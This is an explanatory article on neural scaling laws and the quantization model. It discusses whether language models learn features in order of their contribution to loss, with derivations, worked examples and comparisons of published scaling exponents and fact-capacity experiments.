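# Which features neural networks learn first, and whether their contribution to loss decides the order

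## What does it mean to rank features by their contribution to loss?

Neural networks that predict text make smaller errors when they are larger, see more text or train for longer, and the improvement follows regular curves. Several theories explain these curves by proposing that predicting text takes a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, some of which lower the error far more than others. According to these theories, a network learns the most valuable pieces first, and a larger network also learns more of the less valuable ones. It is hard to test whether networks learn in that order, partly because "most valuable" and "first" each have more than one meaning.

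### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the network predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives examples of what a model can learn this way. Predicting the number after "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic. Naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing a fact about literature, and finishing a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies requires knowing that all three are flowers. Each of these is a feature, meaning a piece of knowledge, a pattern or a skill that a network can learn and that improves some of its predictions.

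The standard score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the network gave the right token a probability of 1/2, its loss there is 1 bit. A probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits, and certainty costs nothing. The loss of the whole network, as in the formula in Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction*, is the mean over all the predicted tokens. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

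Parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine its output, and large models have billions of them. Gradient descent sets their values. For each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction of change in the parameters would lower the loss fastest, then moves them slightly in that direction. Each such move is a training step. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. They can run the same test text through successive checkpoints to find out when the loss on a particular token fell.

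### Scaling laws

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, so multiplying one by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor. The best-known example in language is Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which makes the hundredth most common word about a tenth as common as the tenth. Theories that rank features often assume a similar but somewhat steeper law for how often each feature is useful.

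A scaling law is a power law for the loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the basic form, which for a network with N parameters is

L(N) = E + A / N^α

Here E is the loss that remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. The rest of the loss, L − E, is the reducible loss, and it falls along a straight line of slope −α on a log-log plot.

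The smaller the exponent, the more slowly loss falls as models grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the mean loss of Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 17%. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues for an exponent of 1/3 in well-proportioned models once the floor is subtracted, which would remove a little over half of the reducible loss for the same increase. The two figures are closer than they look because the estimated exponent depends heavily on the floor, and Zhao warns that an error in the floor distorts it.

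A common extension adds a term for the amount of training data, D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

In this form, neither data nor network size can fully replace the other. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but the middle term, which is set by the size of the network, does not change.

A scaling law describes only the mean, so it gives no information about single features. In the mainstream view, as Liu and Gore summarize it, the importance or frequency of features follows a power law, and models learn the more important or frequent ones first, so the loss also falls as a power law. They defend a rival account, in which the exponents come from generic properties of the network and would appear even without a power law in the data. Both accounts predict a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the line is not evidence for the ranking. Testing the ranking requires examining what individual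 networks have learned.

### Frequency and contribution are different rankings

A feature's loss contribution is the amount by which learning it lowers the mean loss. For the feature of rank k, this is the product p_k × Δ_k. The use frequency, p_k, is the fraction of tokens on which the feature improves the prediction, and the per-use gain, Δ_k, is the average fall in loss on those tokens.

Take two invented features:

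| Feature | Use frequency | Per-use gain | Loss contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% of tokens | 0.5 bits | 0.005 bits per token |
| B | 0.2% of tokens | 4 bits | 0.008 bits per token |

Feature A could be a mild stylistic regularity that raises the probability of the right token from 50% to about 71%, and feature B could be a fact that raises it from about 3% to 50%. A is useful five times as often as B, but B reduces the loss eight times as much per use. B therefore lowers the mean loss more and ranks first by contribution, although A ranks first by frequency.

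The literature sometimes fails to distinguish ranking features by how much they reduce loss from ranking them by how often they are used. Michaud and colleagues call their features quanta and treat each one as either fully learned or not learned at all. They introduce quanta by saying that some are more useful than others for reducing loss, but their main calculation orders them by use frequency. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes the same shift, from "descending order of usefulness" to an index by frequency. The shift is legitimate in both cases only because they make the simplifying assumption that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from the same value b to the same value a. The two rankings coincide because these gains are equal.

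Ranking quanta by how often they are used does not strictly require each one to reduce the loss by the same amount per use. Michaud and colleagues also work through a variant in which the loss on a quantum's tokens starts at −log p_k and falls to zero, so rarer quanta save more per use. A quantum used on one token in 100 then saves about 6.6 bits per use, or 0.066 bits per token averaged over all tokens, while one used on one token in 1,000 saves about 10 bits per use, or 0.010 bits per token. The rarer quantum still contributes less overall, though the gap is smaller than it would be with equal savings per use.

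The gain per use also has a rough upper limit. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of less than 16 bits, so few features can reduce the loss by more than that per use, whereas the frequency of use can differ between features by factors of a million. Frequency is therefore a fair proxy for contribution when two features are far apart in the list, but a poor one when they are close together. It is also misleading for features that help only slightly on a great many tokens.

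In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study a mixture of regression tasks, each with many features of decreasing strength. Their theory ranks every feature by its "utility", the frequency of the task times the strength of the feature within it. The loss is squared error, so the units are not bits. In their main experiments, the strength of the j-th feature falls as 1/j², so the second feature of a common task ties with the first feature of a task a quarter as common. Even a frequent task can therefore have features far down the ranking.

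### A contribution depends on what the network has already learned

A feature often has no single, fixed gain, although we have assumed one so far. A small logical task shows why. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combines two hidden values, each 0 or 1, computed from a random input. One value is private to the task and the other is common to all the tasks. The answer is 0 when both values are 1, and 1 otherwise.

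Each of the two values is 1 half of the time, so the answer is 0 a quarter of the time. A network that has learned only this proportion has a loss of 0.81 bits. If it then learns one of the values, its average loss falls to 0.5 bits. When that value is 0, the answer must be 1 and the loss is zero. When it is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the loss is 1 bit. Learning the other value as well brings the loss to zero.

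Whichever value the network learns first therefore reduces the loss by 0.31 bits, and the other reduces it by 0.50. Minniti and colleagues observed the loss on one task plateau near half a bit after the network had learned the private value, then drop sharply when it learned the common one.

Suppose someone later removes one of the two values from the finished network and measures the damage. The loss rises from zero to 0.50 bits. For the value that came first, this is more than the 0.31 bits it saved on arrival. The two removal costs also add up to 1 bit, although the network never had more than 0.81 bits to save. Other ways of combining two parts make the mismatch larger, or reverse it:

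| How the answer depends on two parts | Loss with neither, one, both (bits) | Gain from the first part learned | Gain from the second | Cost of removing one part later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0 only if both parts are 1 | 0.81, 0.50, 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It is 1 only if the parts differ | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either part alone gives the answer | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, learning the first part doesn't reduce the loss until the second is also learned. In the third, the two parts duplicate each other, so removing one doesn't increase the loss, even though the first one learned produced the entire reduction. These results for removal assume that the remaining network predicts as well as it can from what it has left. A real network with a part removed may instead make confident but wrong predictions, which makes the measured increase in loss larger.

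Removing part of a network also removes whatever the network built on that part. Minniti and colleagues use the example of a network learning to compute x⁸, which is much easier once it can square a number and apply the operation repeatedly. Removing the squaring step would also destroy the network's ability to compute x⁸, so the measured increase in loss would include the effect of losing both.

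A feature's contribution to loss is thus well defined only relative to the features already in place. If each token depends on only one feature, the contributions add up the same way in any order, so there is a single fixed ranking. Michaud and colleagues make this assumption in their main calculation. They list the independence of quanta as one of its limitations and suspect that most tokens in natural text depend on several quanta.

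### Three meanings of "first"

Even when researchers agree on how much each feature contributes to loss, the claim that a network learns the top-ranked features first can mean three things. It can mean that these features appear at earlier checkpoints in a single training run than lower-ranked ones. It can mean that they appear in smaller networks, when researchers train networks of different sizes on the same amount of text. Or it can mean that they appear with less training text, when researchers train networks of the same size on different amounts.

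Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured learning separately across training steps, amount of data and model size. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took the middle of its main drop as the token's learning time. They followed a single model of 1.5 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens to study training steps. They trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times, on 1 to 35 billion tokens, to study data. They trained 60 models, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each to study size. Learning times had a similar heavy-tailed spread in all three cases, but this does not mean that the same tokens were learned early in each.

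The orders by training step and by dataset size should be similar in ordinary pretraining, because a network sees most of its text about once, so more steps mean more data. They may still differ because training programs usually lower the learning rate, which scales the size of each parameter change, toward the end of a run. A finished run on half the data has gone through this phase, unlike a checkpoint from the middle of a long run.

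Ranking features by their contribution to loss can match the order in which one large network learns them and still fail across model sizes, because features differ in how much capacity, measured in parameters, a network needs to hold them. Suppose one large feature contributes 0.010 bits per token and takes up 50 units of capacity, while ten small features contribute 0.004 bits each and take up 5 units each. A network with room for 50 units does best with the ten small features, which together save 0.040 bits, and leaves the large one out. A network with room for everything could well learn the large feature first, since no other single feature lowers its loss as much.

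Some evidence suggests that real skills differ in this way. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine fixed computing budgets, varying the balance between parameters and training text within each budget. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for code. Part of the difference came from the training mix, which had almost three times as much factual material as code. But when they varied the mix at the smallest budget, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters than the best model for code at an equal share of relevant text. They hypothesize that this is because facts compress less well than code. The evidence is indirect because each "skill" is an average over whole test sets, and the study measured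 the best split of a budget, not the order in which single features appear.

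## How does the quantization model turn a ranking into a scaling law?

In the quantization model, Michaud and colleagues start from a ranked list of features and derive how loss falls with parameters, data and training steps. They say the closest earlier work is a much simpler model that covers only data.

### Hutter's model

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power of the amount of data, with a small exponent. Ordinary statistical models with a fixed number of parameters give exponents of 1/2 or 1, but measured exponents for large networks are smaller. In his model, each training example is a single feature, such as a word, with a label that the feature determines. The learner is a lookup table that returns the label of any feature in its training data and makes an error on any new feature.

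If feature k turns up in a fraction p_k of examples, the chance that D examples have all missed it is (1 − p_k)^D. The expected error on the next example is then

error(D) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D

Each term is the chance that feature k appears now, times the chance that it never appeared before. The table almost certainly contains features with frequencies well above 1/D and lacks those with frequencies well below it, so the error is roughly the combined frequency of all features rarer than 1/D. When p_k falls as k^−(α+1), this gives an error proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). The value of α/(α+1) is 1/2 for α = 1 and 1/11 for α = 0.1, and Hutter's numerical checks agreed with both.

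Other frequency distributions give different curves. If a fixed number of features are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall exponentially down the list, the error falls as 1/D. Hutter concluded that power laws of some kind are common in the model but mostly have an exponent of 1. The slow decline seen in real networks requires a heavy tail of rare features.

### Why a higher threshold ties the order to frequency

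In Hutter's model, the table learns a feature the first time it appears, so the order depends heavily on chance. If feature A is twice as common as feature B, B still appears first, and is learned first, in a third of runs.

Michaud and colleagues require some larger number of examples, τ, before a network learns a quantum. If τ is 10, B reaches the threshold before A in about 6% of runs. If τ is 100, this happens in fewer than one run in a million. The random delays average out, so the time needed to collect τ examples varies by a fraction of about 1/√τ around its mean. Michaud and colleagues mention this effect as a way to get a less noisy scaling curve, but it also makes the learning order follow frequency more closely.

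It doesn't make the order exact. If A is only 10% more common than B, B still comes first about a quarter of the time at a threshold of 100. Far down the list, a difference of 10% spans many ranks: with α = 0.34, it separates rank 10,000 from roughly rank 10,700. So even under the model's own assumptions, a network should follow the ranking over long stretches of the list and scramble it locally. (These odds assume that examples arrive independently. Real text repeats itself in bursts, which adds more luck.)

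### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues replace Hutter's memorized items with quanta, which can be facts, algorithms or general skills. They then make three conjectures:

1. Many prediction problems break down into separate quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not learned. Which ones it has learned determines its performance.
2. Some quanta reduce loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. Optimally trained networks should learn them in that order, so the effect of scale is only to change how many they have learned.
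3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

The ranking comes from the second conjecture, which applies only to "optimally trained" networks. If all quanta take up equal capacity, a network with limited capacity has the lowest loss when it holds the quanta that reduce loss the most. This does not establish that gradient descent finds that set.

### From the ranking to the loss

Take p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1), where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. On the tokens that rely on a given quantum, let the mean loss be b before the network learns it and a afterwards. A network that has learned exactly the first n quanta then has a mean loss of

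L_n = a (p_1 + … + p_n) + b (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Since the frequencies add up to 1, this simplifies to

L_n = a + (b − a) × (the sum of p_k over all k > n)

The remaining sum is the share of tokens that depend on quanta the network still lacks. An integral approximates it well:

Σ_(k>n) k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫_n^∞ x^−(α+1) dx = n^−α / α

The result is the central formula of the model:

L_n ≈ L_∞ + C n^−α

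where L_∞ = a and C = (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)). The approximation is already good for short lists. With α = 1, the exact share of tokens left over after 10 quanta is 5.8% and the formula gives 6.1%. After 100 quanta, both are about 0.6%.

The model assumes that quanta are discrete, so the loss on each token can take only two values, a and b. It also assumes independence, meaning that each token relies on one quantum, so the total loss is a sum with one term per quantum. Because every quantum is assumed to reduce the loss by the same amount per use, b − a can be factored out of the sum. The loss then follows a power law because the frequencies do.

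The ranking enters through the assumption that the network has learned the first n quanta rather than some other n. This assumption can fail among quanta of similar rank with little effect on the loss. If a network has learned quantum 1,050 but not quantum 1,000, its loss exceeds the formula's prediction by about 6% of one quantum's very small contribution. The mean loss can therefore follow a clean power law even if the network has learned many quanta out of order.

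### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

The formula for L_n contains no parameters or data. To bring them in, Michaud and colleagues ask what limits n in each case.

For scaling with parameters, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that every quantum takes the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for n ≈ N/c quanta, and its reducible loss falls as N^−α. If the kth quantum instead took a number of parameters proportional to k^γ, the first n quanta would need a number of parameters proportional to n^(1+γ), and the exponent would drop from α to α/(1+γ).

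The scaling law for data assumes a network large enough to hold every quantum and a fixed training set that it passes over many times. A set of D examples contains about D p_k uses of quantum k. The last quantum n to reach the threshold τ satisfies D p_n = τ, so n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this into the formula for L_n gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). This exponent is the same as Hutter's because using the same threshold for every quantum changes only the constant.

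When a network sees each text only once, the speed of gradient descent may instead limit how many quanta it learns. A quantum that helps on fewer tokens contributes less to the average gradient, so "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that learning it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T n^(α+1), and S steps are enough for n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. This again assumes that the quanta are independent, so that all of them can develop in parallel without slowing or helping one another. In the paper's toy task, made of many small parity problems, learning time grew more slowly with rarity than 1/p_k, roughly as p_k^−0.81.

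| What limits learning | Quanta learned | Exponent of the loss | Value if α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | N / c | α | 0.34 |
| Training data, D | proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 0.25 |
| Training steps, S | proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 0.25 |

Of the model's assumptions, discreteness matters least for these exponents. If the loss on a quantum's tokens follows a curve g that depends only on the number of relevant examples seen so far, the reducible loss is (b − a) Σ p_k g(D p_k). Replacing the sum with an integral over u = D p_k again gives D^(−α/(α+1)), for any g that falls fast enough. A sudden drop at τ examples is one such curve. The gradual curve g(u) = e^−u is another, and it very nearly describes Hutter's lookup table. Only the constant in front depends on g, so scaling exponents cannot show whether networks learn in steps or smoothly.

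### When rare quanta save more per use

The least realistic simplification is that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is used, and an appendix by Michaud and colleagues relaxes it. In the variant where learning a quantum takes the loss from −log p_k to zero, the quantum's contribution is −p_k log p_k. A rarer quantum reduces the loss more per use, but this gain grows only logarithmically, while the number of uses falls in direct proportion to p_k.

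−p log p increases with p as long as p is below 1/e, or about 37%. A quantum can therefore contribute less than a rarer one only if it helps on more than 37% of tokens. With α = 0.34, even the most common quantum helps on only 28%, so ranking quanta by frequency or by contribution gives the same order.

The scaling law changes a little. The reducible loss becomes n^−α multiplied by the sum of a constant and a term in log n, which makes the curve shallower than a power law with exponent α over a very wide range of n. With α = 0.34, the local slope at a million quanta is about 0.28, so fitting a straight power law there would underestimate α.

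In another variant, each quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor, whatever that probability was before. The scaling law is then an exact power law again, because each use of a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, even when the starting losses differ.

### Do the predicted exponents match published ones?

Nobody can observe α directly, but the model makes a prediction that doesn't involve it. If α_N = α and α_D = α/(α+1), then

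α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N)

The model predicts that the exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. The best-known data for checking this come from the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and fitted the loss as the sum of a parameter term, a data term and a constant. Their exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, whereas the model predicts 0.25 for data when the parameter exponent is 0.34. Michaud and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their own relation than to α_D = α_N, which other theories propose, but they considered the evidence across studies too messy to be conclusive.

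That modest support has since weakened. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of points in a published plot and repeated the fit. They got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The new exponent for data is about five standard errors above the predicted 0.26 and is indistinguishable from the exponent for parameters.

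Two newer studies supply three more pairs. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small two-layer language models on web text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted Farseer, a public collection of runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and SK-Grid, their own grid of 134 runs. All the exponents below come from the same additive formula.

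| Runs | Parameters, measured | Data, measured | Data, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Two-layer models | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The measured exponent for data is above the prediction every time, sometimes slightly and once by a factor of almost two. The exponents are less certain than their two decimal places suggest, which weakens this evidence against the prediction. When Videau and colleagues fitted only the SK-Grid runs that used less compute, the parameter exponent rose from 0.34 to 0.52 and the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.36. A parameter exponent of 0.52 predicts a data exponent of 0.34, close to the measured 0.36. On the Farseer runs that used less compute, the data exponent was below the prediction.

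The additive formula may also be the wrong one to fit. It implies that the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues found that loss falls further when both grow together, and they got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a power, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

Here α and β are fitted constants, and the exponents to compare with the quantization model are αk and βk, which govern the loss when the other resource is unlimited. For SK-Grid they are about 0.23 and 0.20, and the model predicts 0.18 for data, which is within the uncertainty of the fit. For Farseer they are 0.13 and 0.16, so the data exponent is the larger of the two, contrary to the model's prediction.

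In the quantization model, n is set by whichever resource runs out first, so the reducible loss should equal the larger of the two terms. With αk and βk held fixed, the formula above approaches this maximum as k nears zero and gives a plain sum at k = 1. The fitted values of k for Farseer and SK-Grid fall between these extremes, at 0.31 to 0.45, while the fit to the original Chinchilla runs was much closer to a plain sum. Michaud and colleagues had listed the strict bottleneck as a limitation, since larger networks also learn more from the same data.

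Fits that omit the floor add further uncertainty. The exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models came from such a fit, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that including a floor nearly doubles it. The original value of 0.083 predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps. Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06, so here the prediction errs in the opposite direction and is too high.

If α_N = α, and α describes only how often quanta are useful in the text, then how a network is initialized and tuned should not affect α_N. But Barkeshli and colleagues found an exponent for parameters of about 0.35 with the standard method and about 0.5 with one that adjusts initialization and learning rates to the network's width. They call this result preliminary, and the runs also differed in context length and batch size. If it holds up, α_N reflects both how many quanta networks of each size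 have room for and how well those networks train.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to falsify

The predicted exponents depend on the assumptions about cost and thresholds as well as on the three hypotheses, so a wrong exponent does not refute the hypotheses. Changing these assumptions can easily remove a mismatch, as with the Chinchilla refit, which gave exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The model gives exactly these values, with the quanta still learned in order, if α is 0.58 and the capacity cost of a quantum grows with its rank k as k^0.66. Nobody has measured capacity costs well enough to rule this out.

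An independent measurement of α would remove some of this freedom. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure it by sorting 10,000 tokens into clusters according to which parameters of a small Pythia model each token would change in training. Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, and the quantization model predicts a slope of −(α+1). The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so α could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. This range includes both the Pythia exponent of 0.083 and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35.

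A power law in the loss cannot confirm the third hypothesis either. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks to predict random walks on a random graph of about 8,000 nodes, where neither the nodes nor the transitions have power-law frequencies. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Both exponents are well above those for language, so the result is compatible with Hutter's point that a slow decline in loss requires a heavy tail.

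Power-law features can also leave the exponent unchanged. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated artificial sequences from layered grammar rules and gave the rules in one layer power-law frequencies. When networks had to classify whole sequences, the error eventually fell with Hutter's exponent. For next-token prediction, the layered structure of the grammar set the overall slope of the curve, and the frequencies affected only its details.

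A rival theory has the advantage of measurable inputs. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) argues that more data mainly lets a model use words further back in the text. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and a model can exploit them only once it has enough data to distinguish them from chance. The theory combines the rate at which correlations weaken with the rate at which a longer context makes the next token more predictable, and it predicts the exponent for data without any adjustable parameters. Its predictions closely matched the curves of models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory also implies that models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones, but this order is not defined by how often each pattern is used.

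The same paper lists simplified settings in which other researchers have proved the quantization account, including a model of associative memory and a regression problem where single neurons act as the quanta. The quanta are known in advance in those settings, but there is no agreed list for natural text, so a token whose loss falls smoothly can always be explained as depending on many quanta. Eric Michaud, the first author of the quantization model, acknowledged in a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, that no clean experiment could yet falsify the hypothesis. The claim about learning order is easier to test on its own, because experimenters can choose how often each task appears in the training data and then record when a network learns it.

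## How many more low-importance features does a larger model learn?

In the quantization model, the answer depends on where "low importance" begins. Suppose a feature counts as low-importance when its loss contribution is below a threshold ε. The boundary is then the rank at which the contribution, (b − a) p_k, equals ε:

k_ε = ((b − a) / (ζ(α+1) ε))^(1/(α+1))

A network with room for n = N/c quanta holds the first n on the list. It has n − k_ε low-importance quanta if n is greater than k_ε, and none otherwise.

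### The count for networks of different sizes

Just past the boundary, the number of low-importance quanta rises very fast with network size. If k_ε is 10,000, a network with room for 11,000 quanta holds 1,000 low-importance ones, and a network ten times as large holds 100,000. Far past the boundary, the first 10,000 quanta are a negligible part of the total, so the number of low-importance quanta grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

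In the table below, the boundary stays at rank 10,000 and α is 0.083, the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models. Each network has ten times as many parameters as the one above it. The last column shows each network's reducible loss relative to that of a network that has learned nothing.

| Quanta learned | Low-importance quanta | Use frequency of the rarest quantum | Reducible loss that remains |
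|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 token in 270,000 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1 token in 3.3 million | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 1 token in 40 million | 30% |

A network with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many quanta, but its rarest quantum is about 12 times rarer (10^1.083) and its reducible loss is only 17% lower. In the largest of these networks, 99% of the quanta are low-importance, and together they account for a fifth of the network's total reduction in loss.

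These proportions depend on α, which is uncertain. With α = 0.34, the original Chinchilla exponent for parameters, a model ten times larger still learns ten times as many quanta. The rarest quantum it learns is 22 times rarer than the smaller model's rarest, and the reducible loss is 54% lower.

A model with ten times the parameters learns ten times the quanta only if every quantum takes up the same capacity. If the capacity needed rises with a quantum's rank k as k^0.66, the exponent that would reconcile the quantization model with the Chinchilla refit, ten times the parameters hold only four times the quanta. When data is the limit, ten times the text yields 8.4 times the quanta for α = 0.083 and 5.6 times for α = 0.34.

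### Features compete for room

When features differ in cost, filling a network resembles packing a knapsack with a weight limit. The best items to pack are those with the most value per unit of weight. For features, the quantity to rank by is the contribution per parameter, p_k Δ_k / c_k, where c_k is the capacity cost of feature k. If a network holds a feature that saves 0.001 bits per unit of room and lacks one that would save 0.002, giving the second feature some of the first one's room lowers the loss. (This assumes that features are small compared with the network, so that little room goes to waste.)

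The larger a network is, the less a feature has to reduce the loss per parameter for the network to learn it. If the reducible loss is proportional to N^−α, where N is the number of parameters, adding one parameter reduces the loss by an amount proportional to N^−(α+1). With α = 0.083, a network ten times as large has room for features that reduce the loss by a twelfth as much per parameter.

The ranking is simpler for isolated facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) models a fact as a random value, such as a birth year, that nothing else in the text helps to predict. If the value carries H bits of information, storing it takes H bits of capacity, and knowing it reduces the loss by H bits each time the model has to predict it. H cancels, so the loss reduction per bit of storage equals how often the fact is used.

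A fact that saves 12 bits per use reduces loss four times as much as an equally common fact that saves 3 bits, but it also takes four times the capacity, so neither has priority. A network with no spare capacity should therefore rank isolated facts by frequency, even where ranking them by contribution to loss would give a different order. Frequency alone does not determine the rank of skills such as arithmetic, because the bits they save per use have no fixed relation to the capacity they take.

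### How much room a fact takes

Researchers usually measure the capacity for facts in bits per parameter. They train networks on larger and larger sets of random information until the amount stored stops growing. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose work Gu and colleagues build on, measured about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports about 3.6 bits for models in the GPT family, based on hundreds of networks with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. That figure includes all the information a network stores about its specific training set, but not what it has learned about the general process behind the data.

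These figures give a rough estimate of the capacity needed to store information. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), one synthetic biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the person's name. It would take up about 24 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 13 at 3.6 bits per parameter. A network of 100 million parameters that stored nothing else could hold between 4 and 8 million of these biographies.

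Language models also have to store everything else that helps them predict text. Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained Pythia-style models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, of which 10% to 40% came from the biographies. For a given mixture, models below a critical size recalled almost none of the biographical facts. Above that size, recall quickly rose past 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the text.

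A lack of total capacity cannot explain the failures. In one set of runs, models with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies. If each biography contained about 47.6 bits, storing them all would take about 7% of a model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. Recall stayed near zero when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but reached 80% when they made up 40%.

The knapsack account explains this jump. Every biography is equally common, so storing any of them reduces the loss by the same amount per bit of capacity. As long as patterns in web text reduce it more per bit, the best use of capacity is to store no biographies. Once the network is large enough to have stored those patterns, biographies become the best use of the remaining capacity, and the network learns them together. The change also appeared in the validation loss, so it was not an artifact of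 scoring answers as right or wrong.

More training did little to help. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long, with biographies at 20% of the text. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model still recalled almost none. Discarding some biographies worked better, because the remaining ones then appeared more often. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when trained on all 1.28 million biographies or on 62.5% of them, but it recalled 37% when trained on a random half.

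Competing gradients could also keep a network from learning rare facts, so the experiments do not show that capacity is the only cause. As the biographies' share of the text fell, the 70-million-parameter model needed more steps to reach a given recall. The number of steps first grew in inverse proportion to the share, which matches the quantization model's assumption about rare quanta. Below a share of about 40%, it grew much faster, which suggests that limits on capacity and training time interact.

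### How rare a fact can a larger model learn?

Gu and colleagues also derive how common a fact must be for a model of capacity M to learn it. If the loss on web text falls as M^−α, the threshold frequency is

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The quantization model gives the same formula for the frequency of the last quantum that fits, but this is not independent confirmation, because both accounts use a power law for the loss. Gu and colleagues assume this power law, while in the quantization model it follows from an assumed power law for use frequencies. Both accounts also assume that any extra capacity goes where it reduces the loss most.

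To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 synthetic people into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. For each model size, they checked the groups from most to least common and stopped at the first with recall below 80%. The frequency of that group, the threshold, was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The predicted exponent was 1.283, because they had fitted α = 0.283 to the loss on web text. A model ten times as large learned facts about 14 times rarer, compared with a prediction of 19 times. Because the check stopped at the first failure, it would miss any rarer groups that a model had learned out of order.

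The evidence from real facts is rougher. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of varying fame. They used Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency in the training text. Within each family, larger models answered reliably about less popular entities, and the popularity needed for reliable answers followed roughly a power law in model size. The slopes differed between families, which also differ in architecture and training text.

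*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) covers far more models. Its test has 1,400 factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active count, as one would expect if facts are stored throughout the network.

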